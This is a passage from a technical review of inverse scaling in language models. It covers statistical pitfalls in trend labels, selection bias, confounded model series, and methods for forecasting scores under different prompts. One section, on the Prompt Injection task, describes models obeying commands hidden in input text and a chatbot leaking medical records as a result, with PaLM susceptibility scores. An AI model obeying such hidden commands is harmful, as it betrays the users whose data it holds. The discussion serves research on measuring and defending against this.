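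There are two main replies to the claim that jumps are only a product of the metric. The first is that a jump in exact match can matter to users even if $p$ rose smoothly, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. The second is that the metric explains some jumps but not all of them. Wu and Lo used a score that gives partial credit for the probability of the right option, and they still found benchmarks on which performance stayed flat and then improved sharply.

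Plotting accuracy alongside the average gap in log-probability between the right option and the most probable wrong one is a useful check on a change of direction. If only accuracy changes direction, the reversal may come from a few questions on which the model gave these two options nearly equal probability.

### Scores that require no skill

The right answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so accuracy measures only how often a model says "Yes". With the default prompt, PaLM scored 100.0% at 1 billion parameters and 0.0% at 8 billion, the same scores a model would get by always saying "Yes" or always saying "No", respectively.

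The check is to add invalid arguments, such as "if P then Q; Q; so P". If a model says "Yes" to a share $y$ of the valid arguments and a share $z$ of the invalid ones, its accuracy on a balanced test is

$$\frac{y + (1-z)}{2}$$

The dataset contains only valid arguments, for which the correct answer is "Yes". If half the arguments were invalid, always answering "Yes" or always answering "No" would score 50%, and the fall from 100% to 0% would disappear. The later rise to 76.0% at 540 billion parameters could come from better logic or from a growing preference for "Yes", and we can't tell which without testing the models on invalid arguments.

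A model that guesses can also look skilled if the model it is compared with does worse than guessing. This affects some of the strongest cases of inverse scaling that Saxena and colleagues found. The table shows the scores from their reruns of three cases with the original prompt.

| Subtask | Smaller model | Larger model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic Detection (find the real photograph) | InternVL 2B: 23.5% | InternVL 30B: 2.3% | 25% |
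| Multi-view Reasoning (which way did the camera move?) | Qwen 8B: 51.9% | Qwen 32B: 24.1% | 50% |
| Jigsaw (find the missing piece) | Qwen 4B: 80.7% | Qwen 30B: 64.0% | 50% |

The smaller model shows clear skill only on Jigsaw and scores at about chance on the other two tasks. The larger models' failures are real, but to be wrong on 76% of two-option questions, Qwen 32B must have picked up information about the camera's movement and drawn the opposite conclusion from it. A prompt that corrected this one mistake could raise the score substantially.

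The researchers also tested whether a preference for certain answer letters produced the strongest cases, by reordering the answer options. The smaller model stayed ahead every time, but the size of its lead varied. On Jigsaw, Qwen 4B led Qwen 32B by 30 questions in the original order and by 9 in the reverse order.

### Too few questions

If a model has probability $p$ of answering a randomly drawn question correctly, the standard error of its score on $n$ questions is

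$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 questions and an accuracy $p$ near 0.5, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues label the Jurassic-1 trend on NeQA with the CoT prompt as positive, but accuracy rises by only 2 points from the smallest model to the largest (49%, 53% and 51%). Detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% power at the 5% significance level would require about 9,800 questions for each model if the errors were independent, but NeQA has only 1,718.

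Comparing labels is also a weak way to show that a prompt changed the direction, because one trend can barely qualify as "inverse" and another as "positive" even though the two hardly differ. Testing the tilt directly is better. The tilt combines four scores, each with a standard error of about 5 points, so its standard error is about $5\sqrt{4}=10$ points.

| Family | Zero-shot, smallest to largest | CoT, smallest to largest | Tilt | Tilt in standard errors |
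|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 54 to 33 | 48 to 65 | 38 | 3.9 |
| Jurassic-1 | 59 to 49 | 49 to 51 | 12 | 1.2 |

GPT-3's reversal is far larger than sampling error would normally produce, and Jurassic-1's is not. (This calculation treats the four scores as independent, although the questions are the same. Resampling the questions while keeping the four answers to each one together would be more exact.)

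When two models answer the same questions, only the questions on which they disagree help show which is better. In one case from Saxena and colleagues, on recognising actions, Qwen 4B answered 10 of these questions correctly and Qwen 30B answered the other 5. If the two models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be right on any of these questions, and the smaller model would be right on at least 10 of the 15 by chance 15% of the time.

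The researchers applied this test to all 375 cases, and 133 passed at the 5% level. But they had searched 10,434 comparisons to find these cases, and hundreds of that many would pass by chance even if the models were equally good. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 16 cases still passed. With the same correction, the larger model did significantly better in 2,478 comparisons. The evidence for inverse scaling is therefore strong for a few subtasks but weak for most of the 375 cases.

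### Cases chosen because the smaller model won

A smaller model's measured lead is partly real and partly luck. Researchers who keep only the cases with large leads will tend to keep those in which luck favoured the smaller model. When they measure those cases again, the luck does not repeat, so the average lead shrinks towards its real size. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose two equally good models disagree on 30 of the questions in a subtask. The smaller one will lead by at least 5 questions about 18% of the time by chance alone, and its average lead in those cases will be 8. On a new set of questions, its average lead would be zero.

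In the vision-language study, the median lead was also 8 before CoT and 0 after it. The exact match is a coincidence, since 30 is an invented number, but the example shows that selection alone could produce a change of that size. The real effect of selection was probably smaller because the CoT run used the same questions, so some of the luck carried over.

Saxena and colleagues repeated the direct prompt on different hardware for six of the ten strongest cases. Individual leads changed by up to 11 questions, but the average lead was 31.5 both times. Reversing the options reduced it to 24. The strongest cases are therefore fairly stable on these questions. Almost half of the 375 cases had leads of only 5 to 7 questions, which are much more likely to be luck.

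The same problem affects the brevity experiment. Hakim tested the brief prompt only on the 115 problems where small models had done better, and large models gained 26 points while small ones lost 3. Hakim argues that both groups would have changed alike if verbosity were incidental, and takes the difference as evidence that large models overthink. But because the problems were selected this way, regression to the mean also predicts that large models' scores will rise and small models' will fall. The scores moved in those directions under the answer-only prompt too.

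#### A held-out design

To separate the effect of a prompt from the effect of selection, researchers can choose cases with one set of data and test them with another:

1. Split each subtask's questions into two halves at random.
2. Run the direct prompt on the first half and list the subtasks on which the smaller model leads.
3. For those subtasks, run both models on the second half with the direct prompt and with CoT.
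4. Subtract the smaller model's lead with CoT from its lead with the direct prompt, using only the second half.

Jigsaw, with 150 questions, could be split this way, but a subtask with 20 questions is too small. In Hakim's experiment each case is a single problem, so splitting the models would make more sense. Researchers would select the problems using results from one group of small and large models, then test another group on them under both prompts.

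It would also help to check how CoT affects the 5,000 comparisons in the vision-language study where the larger model led by at least 5 questions. If CoT shrank those leads too, part of the shrinkage in the 375 cases would be due to selection. This comparison isn't possible with the results from Saxena's team or Hakim, who applied their new prompts only to cases that the smaller models had won.

Thirteen of the vision-language subtasks showed inverse scaling in at least three of the four model families. This replication makes chance a less likely explanation, because a lucky pattern in one family's answers would not usually recur in another's. It does not rule out a faulty answer key, which could produce the same trend in several families.

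### Models that differ in more than size

The smallest PaLM model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion. It was not in the original PaLM paper, and Wei and colleagues added it to extend the curves to a smaller scale. It is the first point in every U-shaped trend they report, so a fall in performance between the first two models could reflect the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters.

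Leaving this model out changes half of the U-shaped labels under the default prompts:

| Task | 8B, 62B, 540B | With the 1B model | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 20.0, 44.8, 88.3 | U-shaped | Positive |
| Modus Tollens | 0.0, 57.7, 76.0 | U-shaped | Positive |
| Resisting Correction | 72.8, 76.7, 82.7 | U-shaped | Positive |
| NeQA | 46.3, 29.0, 40.0 | U-shaped | U-shaped |
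| Memo Trap | 33.5, 31.0, 40.2 | U-shaped | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 37.8, 26.8, 59.9 | U-shaped | U-shaped |

The smaller training set probably doesn't fully explain the early decline on Hindsight Neglect, since Anthropic's and DeepMind's models also declined on it. The main effects of the worked demonstration also hold when the smallest model is excluded. Scores with reasoning still rise from 52.7% to 89.0% on NeQA and from 54.6% to 83.4% on Into the Unknown, though the rise on Redefine shrinks from 24 points to 9.

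Other series have similar problems. DeepMind trained the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla on 199 billion tokens and the 1-billion-parameter one on 314 billion. The four GPT-3 models are more comparable because each was trained on 300 billion tokens.

In the vision-language study, 104 of the 375 cases compare models with different classes of vision encoder, the part that turns an image into input for the language model. The Gemma 3 models share one frozen encoder and still produced 26 cases, so encoder differences can't explain every case.

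Hakim compares models from different developers and with different kinds of training. The complete model list shows the 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek as a base model from 2023, while at least two of the three small models in the prompt experiment had been trained to follow instructions. Because of these differences, a weak score from DeepSeek is little evidence about the effect of size.

Researchers can check whether the trend keeps its direction when they leave out each end of the curve in turn. They can also repeat the test on a series of models trained on the same data with the same method.

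### Corrections to the PaLM results

Ordinary mistakes have changed some trend labels. Wei and colleagues list their own mistakes, which show that a small error can change the label of a trend with only four data points.

| Mistake | Effect of correcting it |
|---|---|
| The second version of the paper swapped the 62-billion-parameter model's scores on NeQA and Hindsight Neglect | NeQA changed from inverse to U-shaped; Hindsight Neglect stayed U-shaped |
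| The Prize's first data release contained an error in Redefine | With one random demonstration, Redefine changed from inverse to flat |
| The paper gave 850 billion training tokens for Anthropic's models instead of 400 billion | The estimates of their compute fell by about half; no label changed |

Jason Wei found the swap when he reran the tasks for the third version. This mistake had therefore caused the drop from three U-shaped first-round tasks to two, which had seemed to result from the return to the contest's prompts.

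According to the note about Redefine, all the remaining inverse tasks became U-shaped after one demonstration when the corrected data was used. The results table lists Redefine as flat, which fits its scores better. Because the paper publishes every model's score, readers can catch such differences and apply their own rule for what counts as a rise or a fall.

### A procedure for testing a change of direction

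1. Before running the new prompt, choose the tasks, the models and the size of change that will count. If earlier results guided the choice of tasks, use new questions.
2. Score both prompts by the same rule, and report the share of unreadable answers for each model.
3. Mix the right answers so that no constant reply scores above guessing, and mark the guessing level on the graph.
4. Calculate the tilt and its standard error from answers to the same questions. Don't compare labels such as "inverse" and "positive".
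5. Report the changes at the smallest and largest models separately. If most of the tilt comes from the smallest model getting worse, the prompt has not drawn much more ability out of the largest.
6. Repeat the analysis with a metric based on probabilities, without each end model in turn, and on a second model family.

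## Extrapolating to larger models under different prompts

A change of direction that passes every check in that procedure still describes only the models tested. To forecast a larger model's score, a researcher has to extend a trend, and on some tasks the trend rises under one prompt and falls under another.

### Scale and elicitation together

Let $f(s,e)$ be the score on a task of a model with scale $s$ (here the logarithm of its training compute) under elicitation $e$. A scaling trend holds $e$ fixed and varies $s$, so it is one slice of $f$. For PaLM on NeQA, Wei and colleagues published four slices:

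| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| One random demonstration | 51.7 | 56.0 | 34.7 | 52.7 |
| Plain fixed demonstration | 53.7 | 54.7 | 32.7 | 61.7 |
| Worked demonstration (CoT) | 53.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 89.0 |

Each row shows a scaling trend, and each column shows how the prompt affects one model. Between 8 and 62 billion parameters, the score falls by 17 to 22 points in the first three rows and rises by 17 in the last. The claim "Answering negated questions gets worse with scale" is therefore incomplete without the prompt, the scoring rule and the range of sizes. A complete version is that PaLM's accuracy on NeQA falls between 8 and 62 billion parameters with the default prompt and option-probability scoring.

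Unlike model sizes, prompts usually have no natural order, so there is no obvious halfway point between a hint and a worked demonstration, and no way to extend the table to an untried prompt. Some features of prompts can be ordered, such as the number of demonstrations or the share of a solution that the prompt reveals. Two of the forecasting methods below use such a feature as a second axis, alongside scale.

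Plotting task scores against pretraining loss instead of compute doesn't remove the problem. Lourie and colleagues describe a line of work that does this because loss tracks ability closely as long as the training text stays the same. But a model's pretraining loss doesn't depend on the prompt it later receives. If loss falls steadily from each model in a family to the next, the new axis changes only the spacing between models, and scores under each prompt still rise or fall between the same models.

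### A back-test on PaLM

McKenzie and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both warn that the direction of a trend in smaller models may not hold in larger ones. The PaLM scores allow a rough test of whether the prompt affects this. Suppose the 540-billion-parameter model did not exist yet, and a forecaster assumed that each score would keep moving in the direction it had moved between 1 and 62 billion parameters. The table compares that earlier change with the step that followed, in percentage points. (This is new arithmetic on the published scores, not a test that Wei and colleagues ran. It uses the preprint, in which the largest model scores 32.5% on Sig Figs with CoT, not the 43.1% of the EMNLP version.)

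| Task | Default, 1B to 62B | Default, 62B to 540B | CoT, 1B to 62B | CoT, 62B to 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | −14.7 | +11.0 | +15.6 | +19.7 |
| Memo Trap | −23.6 | +9.2 | +85.9 | −7.9 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | −4.8 | +0.1 | +40.2 | +10.2 |
| Into the Unknown | −14.4 | +0.7 | +13.0 | +23.0 |
| Modus Tollens | −42.3 | +18.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Redefine | −14.8 | −12.6 | +17.0 | +6.6 |
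| Sig Figs | −14.0 | +33.1 | −17.4 | +18.3 |
| Hindsight Neglect | −1.9 | +43.5 | +35.9 | +6.3 |
| Resisting Correction | −15.9 | +6.0 | +98.5 | −1.2 |
| Repetitive Algebra | +22.6 | +46.0 | +49.4 | +13.3 |

With the default prompt, six of the ten trends reverse, two barely move and only two continue. With chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, six continue, two reverse and two are already at the ceiling. These counts suggest that results from small models predict the largest model's results much better when the models reason first.

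The advantage mostly disappears on closer inspection. Scores on six tasks changed by at least 1.5 points at the last step under both prompts. The forecast was equally accurate with either prompt on four of these tasks, so the whole difference on these six comes from NeQA and Hindsight Neglect. The result also depends on the 1-billion-parameter model, which had far less training text than the others. The next table repeats the count for all four prompts with the 8-billion-parameter model as the starting point. A change of less than 1.5 points at the last step counts as neither continuing nor reversing the trend.

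| Prompt | From 1B: continued, reversed, neither | From 8B: continued, reversed, neither |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2, 6, 2 | 5, 3, 2 |
| One random demonstration | 5, 5, 0 | 6, 4, 0 |
| Plain fixed demonstration | 3, 5, 2 | 4, 4, 2 |
| Worked demonstration (CoT) | 6, 2, 2 | 5, 3, 2 |

Without the smallest model, the default prompt and CoT give identical counts.

Always guessing that the largest model would do better would have been more accurate than extrapolating the trends, both with the default prompt and with CoT. With each prompt, that guess is right on seven of the eight tasks where performance changed. The CoT trends predicted well mainly because most of them were already rising.

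Forecasting the score itself is even harder. One method draws a straight line through the scores of the 1-billion and 62-billion models against the logarithm of compute, then extends it to the largest model, limiting forecasts to between 0 and 100. Its average error is 20.8 points with the default prompt and 8.5 with CoT. Assuming the largest model scores the same as the 62-billion model gives average errors of 18.1 and 10.7. A line through the 8-billion and 62-billion models is less accurate than that assumption with both prompts, with average errors of 18.9 and 13.8.

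Ten tasks in one model family can't establish a general rule, and these ten are unusual because they came from a contest to find tasks on which scores fall with scale. The organisers checked for those falls on models that took up to about $5.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train. That range includes the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, at $2.9 \times 10^{23}$, but the largest PaLM is well beyond it, at $2.5 \times 10^{24}$. The contest therefore selected for a decline over the model sizes used to make the forecast, but not at the larger size used to test it. If scores on most tasks eventually rise, this selection alone would produce many reversals under the default prompt. A random sample of tasks would probably show fewer.

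### Best-prompt curves

Instead of choosing one prompt, a researcher can use the best-prompt curve:

$$b(s)=\max_e f(s,e)$$

The table shows this curve for four Prize tasks, along with the prompt each score came from. "Random" and "fixed" refer to the two kinds of plain demonstration.

| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the Unknown | 52.2 (fixed) | 54.6 (CoT) | 60.4 (CoT) | 83.4 (CoT) |
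| NeQA | 53.7 (fixed, CoT) | 56.0 (random) | 69.3 (CoT) | 89.0 (CoT) |
| Redefine | 71.5 (default) | 68.2 (random) | 67.1 (random) | 71.4 (CoT) |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 (default) | 87.1 (CoT) | 42.0 (CoT) | 52.2 (CoT) |

The declines on Into the Unknown and NeQA disappear. Performance on Redefine dips by about 4 points and ends where it started, so with the best available prompt, 540 times as many parameters bring no gain. Pattern Match Suppression shows no clear trend. Sig Figs still dips before its final rise, and Memo Trap still falls at the last step.

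Averaged over the ten accuracy tasks, the best-prompt scores across the four model sizes are 55.2, 67.4, 70.5 and 83.9, compared with 52.7, 36.5, 40.3 and 55.9 for the default prompt. The average trend therefore changes from U-shaped to positive. Most of the difference comes from the two middle sizes, where the default prompt scored lowest.

If the best-prompt curve is higher at a large size than at a small one, at least one prompt's score must also rise between the two sizes. Let $e^*$ be the best prompt at the large size. The small model's score with $e^*$ can't exceed its own best score, so it must be lower than the large model's score with $e^*$. If every prompt gave a falling trend, the best-prompt curve would therefore fall too. But one prompt's score can rise without raising the best-prompt curve, as on Redefine, where the CoT trend rises by 24 points and the best-prompt curve stays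 level because the smallest model did better with the default prompt.

These curves are also biased upward. Wei and colleagues measured every prompt on the same test questions used to pick the best one, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If four prompts were equally good and their errors were independent, the best measured score would exceed the true one by about 1.03 standard errors on average. On the contest's version of NeQA, which has 300 questions, that is about 3 percentage points for a model that guesses. The real excess is smaller because errors on the same questions are partly correlated.

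Reporting each model's best prompt overstates its accuracy most when the prompts score about the same. For the smallest PaLM on NeQA, three of the four prompts are within 2 points of each other, and the best score of 53.7% is consistent with guessing. For the largest PaLM, CoT leads by 27 points, so luck hardly matters. Selecting the best prompt therefore probably raises the low end of the curve and makes the rise look slightly less steep than it is. This bias can be removed by picking each model's prompt on half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half.

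In another respect, the curves may be too low, because four handwritten prompts are a small sample of the possible ones. A best-prompt curve also doesn't make the largest model easier to forecast. In the same back-test, five of the ten curves continue in their earlier direction, three reverse, and two are at the ceiling. When the curves start from the 8-billion-parameter model, four continue and four reverse.

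### Prompts that work only above some size

A researcher who can afford only small models may never see that a prompt is useful. The table shows how many points PaLM gained when Wei and colleagues added reasoning to the fixed demonstration.

| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 0.0 | −2.0 | +36.6 | +27.3 |
| Into the Unknown | −4.8 | +3.8 | +32.0 | +35.9 |
| Redefine | −21.5 | −2.7 | +0.2 | +6.1 |
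| Hindsight Neglect | +0.9 | +42.5 | +29.5 | +10.4 |

On NeQA, someone who tested only the two smaller models would have concluded that reasoning has no effect. On Redefine, even results from the three smaller models would have suggested that it is useless or harmful.

Such results are hard to extrapolate. Suppose a prompt adds nothing below some scale $s^*$ and $g(s-s^*)$ points above it. Every model below $s^*$ then shows zero gain, whatever the values of $s^*$ and $g$. The results fit a prompt that starts to work on the next larger model as well as one that never works. A test with more questions would help only if the gain begins gradually. With 300 questions, an early gain of 1 or 2 points would be too small to distinguish from noise.

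Because the threshold also differs between tasks, a size that is large enough on one task says little about another.

Weak models can fail to benefit even from very direct help. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part or all of a worked solution to each problem, reworded so that it did not state the final answer. They used Delphi, a series of open models trained the same way with increasing amounts of compute. On the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, models trained with less than $10^{22}$ operations scored at most 12% even when the prompt opened with the whole solution. A lack of information apparently doesn't explain these low scores, since the prompt contained everything except the final answer.

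### Forecasts from many model families

Pooling many model families can make up for the shortage of sizes within each one. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. They found that three numbers per model capture about 97% of the variation in these scores. The first, a sort of general ability, captures nearly 80% alone.

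They use these three numbers, written $S$, in place of compute. For a task on which a model has accuracy $Y$, the basic form of their law is

$$\log\frac{Y}{1-Y}\approx \beta\cdot S+\alpha$$

Within each model family, $S$ rises roughly linearly with the log of training compute, but the line differs between families. This allows families that get different amounts of ability from the same compute to share a curve.

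Ruan and colleagues fitted a separate $\beta$ and $\alpha$ for each elicitation method. On GSM8K, the methods were plain solved examples, eight worked examples with reasoning, and self-consistency, which combines the answers from five sampled chains of reasoning. They fitted the curves on 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The forecasts matched the stronger models' scores well and were more reliable than forecasts based on compute or parameter count. The gain from adding reasoning grew much faster with ability than the further gain from self-consistency.

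This result weakens the warning about small models. A prompt's benefit to larger models can be predicted from smaller ones if many of them lie just above the point where the prompt starts to work, which is more likely with 47 models than with 4. Twelve well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47.

Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them on 20 models released afterwards, so the curves could not have been fitted to those models' results. They report reasonable forecasts overall but describe the one for plain prompting as "a bit off". In this test, then, performance was harder to forecast with plain prompting than with prompts that included reasoning.

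In principle, the method could forecast a trend that changes direction with the prompt, because the separately fitted $\beta$ could make one curve fall and another rise. Within a model family, however, the right-hand side is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, so a single curve can't change direction and the method can't forecast U-shaped trends. The tests also use tasks on which stronger models do better, so they give no evidence about distractor tasks. Finally, the method takes a new model's benchmark scores as input, so forecasting a model that nobody has trained yet requires forecasting those scores first.

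The families pooled in this way also benefit differently from prompts. Phi models, whose developers relied heavily on synthetic training text, began to benefit from reasoning at lower compute than other families, but their gains then grew more slowly. Models trained on code showed a similar pattern. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) includes such differences between families in its scaling law.

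*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula with a small neural network, trained on the records of 144 training runs to predict how a model's accuracy will develop. The network predicts a task's scores for the rest of a new run from the scores during the first 20% and the probabilities the model gives to individual words of ordinary text. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though those curves used the true future loss. The logistic curves' error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar models.

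Because the network assumes no particular shape, it can forecast a decline as easily as a rise. But it extends a single model's training run, so it needs data from the first fifth of the larger model's training, whereas the forecast in the PaLM back-test had to be made without any data from the larger model. The network also doesn't take the prompt as an input, so a forecast for one prompt gives no information about results under another.

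### Formulas with a term for the prompt

Two other methods put one feature of the prompt into the law. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, use prompt length, which they vary by adding up to 511 demonstrations. For training compute $C$ and a prompt of $n$ tokens, their formula is

$$f(C,n)=\left[1-e^{-A(C/C_0)^{\alpha}}\right]\left[1-e^{-B(n/n_0)^{\beta}}\right]$$

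multiplied by a penalty that takes effect when the prompt is longer than the model can handle. Each bracket rises towards 1 and levels off. Multiplying them means that extra demonstrations help a model only as far as it is able to use them. *Context Scaling* (2026), an overview of research on longer prompts, classes the formula as a "restricted" scaling law.

The researchers fitted the forecasting method to 12 variants of Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, then tested it on five other models. The table shows the observed score minus the forecast score, in points out of 100.

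| Model | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +6.6 | +26.0 | +5.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | +5.7 | +0.8 | −5.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +6.9 | +5.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | −0.2 | −3.1 | −2.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | +2.4 | −9.9 | −5.4 |

The formula's average error is about 4 points for arithmetic and translation and 9 for common sense. That is good for a formula fitted to two model sizes, though the five models differ in compute by a factor of only about 80, not the three orders of magnitude the paper claims. When Montgomery and colleagues refitted the formula without prompts longer than 10,000 tokens, it predicted scores on those prompts to within 1.7 points for arithmetic, 6.7 for common sense and 0.6 for translation.

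*Hinted Scaling Laws* addresses a different problem. On a hard test, small models all score near zero, which leaves no trend to extend. Hints make the test easier, so the small models' scores become informative. Let $H$ be the strength of the hint, with $H=0$ for the original test. The law is

$$f(s,H)=\max\left(F,\;L+(A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 s+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $L$ and $A$ are its lower and upper limits after rescaling, and $F$ is a floor. van Adrichem and colleagues fit this to small models at every hint strength, then set $H=0$ and read off the forecast for a large one.

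They tried three kinds of hint: showing the first part of a solution, showing the whole solution with some words hidden, and mixing in the next-token predictions of a stronger model that can see the solution. With the third kind, Delphi models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations were enough to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with $10^{23}$ to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to $10^{22}$ operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

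Across all families and tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. The gap is partly due to the choice of cases. The main comparison leaves out tests on which every model in a family scored above zero, and an ordinary scaling law would do better on those tests. The Delphi forecasts also needed several training runs for most model sizes. With a single run per size, their average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

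Neither formula can describe a trend whose direction changes with the prompt. In the formula of Montgomery and colleagues, both bracketed terms can only increase, so more compute never lowers the score at any prompt length. In the hinted law, the effect of scale has the sign of $\beta_1$ at every hint strength, so if the prediction falls with scale at $H=0$, it falls or stays flat at every other $H$. This limitation matters little for mathematics tests, but on NeQA either formula would have to be wrong for the default prompt or for CoT.

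The Delphi experiments contain a hint of such a reversal. When the stronger model's predictions carry a lot of weight, an evaluated model's own preferences can lower its score. A model so weak that it has almost no preferences may then score higher than a better one, so scores need not rise with scale at high values of $H$.

Adding a term $\beta_4 sH$ inside $\sigma$ would let the direction of the scaling trend in the hinted law depend on $H$, because the effect of scale would have the sign of $\beta_1+\beta_4H$. If $\beta_1=-1$ and $\beta_4=2$, for example, scores fall with scale when $H$ is below 0.5 and rise when it is above. For any fixed $H$, scores would still only rise or only fall with scale, so the law would miss U-shaped trends.

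The formula that Zhang and colleagues proposed for NeQA produces a U shape because it combines two abilities that each improve with scale: knowing the original answer and switching away from it when the question is negated. A forecaster could measure each ability separately in small models under the prompt of interest, extend both trends and combine them, rather than guess where the score will turn. This works only if the separate tests measure the abilities that the task uses, and on NeQA the measure of switching was so poor that some predictions were off by about 30 points.

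## Default use, best elicitation and future methods

Most of the forecasts in the last section extend the trend from a single way of testing a model. The right way to test depends on the purpose of the forecast. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot will misread negated questions needs scores under the prompts its customers write. A safety team worried about misuse needs the highest score a determined person could get, perhaps with a technique nobody has invented yet.

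### Three scores for one model

Let $f(s,e)$ again be the score of a model of scale $s$ under elicitation $e$. Suppose that people use method $e$ in a share $w_e$ of their requests, and let $E_t$ be the set of methods known at time $t$. The average score in ordinary use is

$$u(s)=\sum_e w_e f(s,e)$$

and the best score with the methods known at time $t$ is

$$b_t(s)=\max_{e\in E_t} f(s,e)$$

With methods that people find by some later time $t+\Delta$, the best score is $b_{t+\Delta}(s)$. An average can't exceed a maximum, and people rarely lose a method once they have it, so

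$$u(s)\le b_t(s)\le b_{t+\Delta}(s)$$

This fixes the order of the scores but not their trends. As models grow, $u$ can fall while $b_t$ rises.

The scores also differ in how well they can be measured. A sample of real requests gives an estimate of $u$. A best-prompt curve covers only tested prompts, so it can underestimate $b_t$. Today's measurements set no upper limit on $b_{t+\Delta}$ below the top of the scale.

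The shares $w_e$ also change. Many current models reason by default, so ordinary use now includes a method that experimenters once had to add.

### Prompt injection under each forecast

Prompt Injection, the Prize task most directly about security, tests whether a model avoids obeying a command hidden in a sentence. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a chatbot with access to medical records could leak them if it obeyed such a command.

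The published PaLM scores are losses. Taking $e^{-\text{loss}}$ turns them into typical probabilities of the correct continuation, in percent:

| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 74 | 17 | 11 | 18 |
| One random demonstration added | 90 | 45 | 30 | 67 |

The largest model is far more vulnerable than the smallest with the default prompt, but adding the demonstration removes most of the largest model's vulnerability. A forecaster who extended the default trend would therefore give an application's developer quite different advice from one who extended the trend with the demonstration.

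The developer could act on the better result, because developers write an application's prompt once for all its users. But the demonstration contains a hidden command much like those in the test, and an attacker can choose a different kind of command.

Methods found later could move the trend in either direction. McKenzie and colleagues expect models to keep getting more susceptible to these attacks as they grow, because training doesn't separate instructions from other text. They suggest that training with special markers for each part of the input might remove the problem. Attackers will also find new methods to make the model fail, and the inequality above holds only when everyone is trying to raise the score.

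### What a reversal shows

When a demonstration turns a falling trend into a rising one, this suggests that the larger models already had the ability. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, and one example contains little information, so most of what the model does with it must come from training. Wei and colleagues likewise describe demonstrations as encouragement to do the intended task.

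Wei and colleagues also concede that the main limitation is that most people who use language models don't put demonstrations in their prompts. They therefore say that the four tasks on which PaLM's performance still declines with scale by default need more study, even though better prompts change those trends. Someone also has to write the demonstrations and the reasoning by hand for each task. McKenzie and colleagues repeat this point and ask for methods that don't spell out how to do the task.

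Writing prompts by hand takes effort, and it also requires knowing how the model fails. To write a good demonstration for NeQA, you have to know that models overlook the "not", and someone who has just typed a negated question usually doesn't. Handmade prompts can therefore fix only the failures that people have already diagnosed, and users will encounter the others as often as they would with a default prompt.

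Both readings can be right about the same model. The largest PaLM scored much higher on Into the Unknown with the worked demonstration than by default. The higher score is evidence of what the model can do with help, and the default score is closer to what a user would get.

The demonstration supplies a method, and how much of the higher score came from that method is still disputed. When the prompt only included the instruction to think step by step, which supplies no method, performance on that task still declined with scale, so there is little evidence that PaLM would have found the method itself.

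Developers can sometimes build a fix into the model, so users don't have to ask for it. McKenzie and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues, who used training on human preferences to reverse a trend towards repeating common misconceptions. They also cite Ganguli and colleagues, who reversed trends in demographic bias by having models write text against their own biases before answering. But Perez and colleagues found that preference training also introduced political biases that grew with model size.

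### Gains expressed as training compute

A 10-point gain on one test is hard to compare with a 10-point gain on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ reaches some score with the help of a technique, and a model without it would need compute $C'$ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

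$$\frac{C'}{C}$$

For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from tools on those tests is equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 20. The table gives some of the other estimates.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer, compared with no technique |
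|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a language test; less elsewhere | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| An agent that splits up the task and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding test | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |
| Further training on cleaned science text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | No change |
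| The same training, plus a majority vote over many answers | Over 6 on science tests, over 2,000 on mathematics | Over 16 times for science, over 64 for mathematics |

Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5. Where a technique needed extra training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The same technique can have very different gains on different tests, as the last two rows show.

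These figures are rough, and Davidson and colleagues say they don't have high confidence in any single one. They ran no experiments and took the scores from other papers, so many of the estimates are only lower limits. They also calculated each gain only at the model size used in the original paper. This left open how the gains change with size, which is the most important question for a scaling trend.

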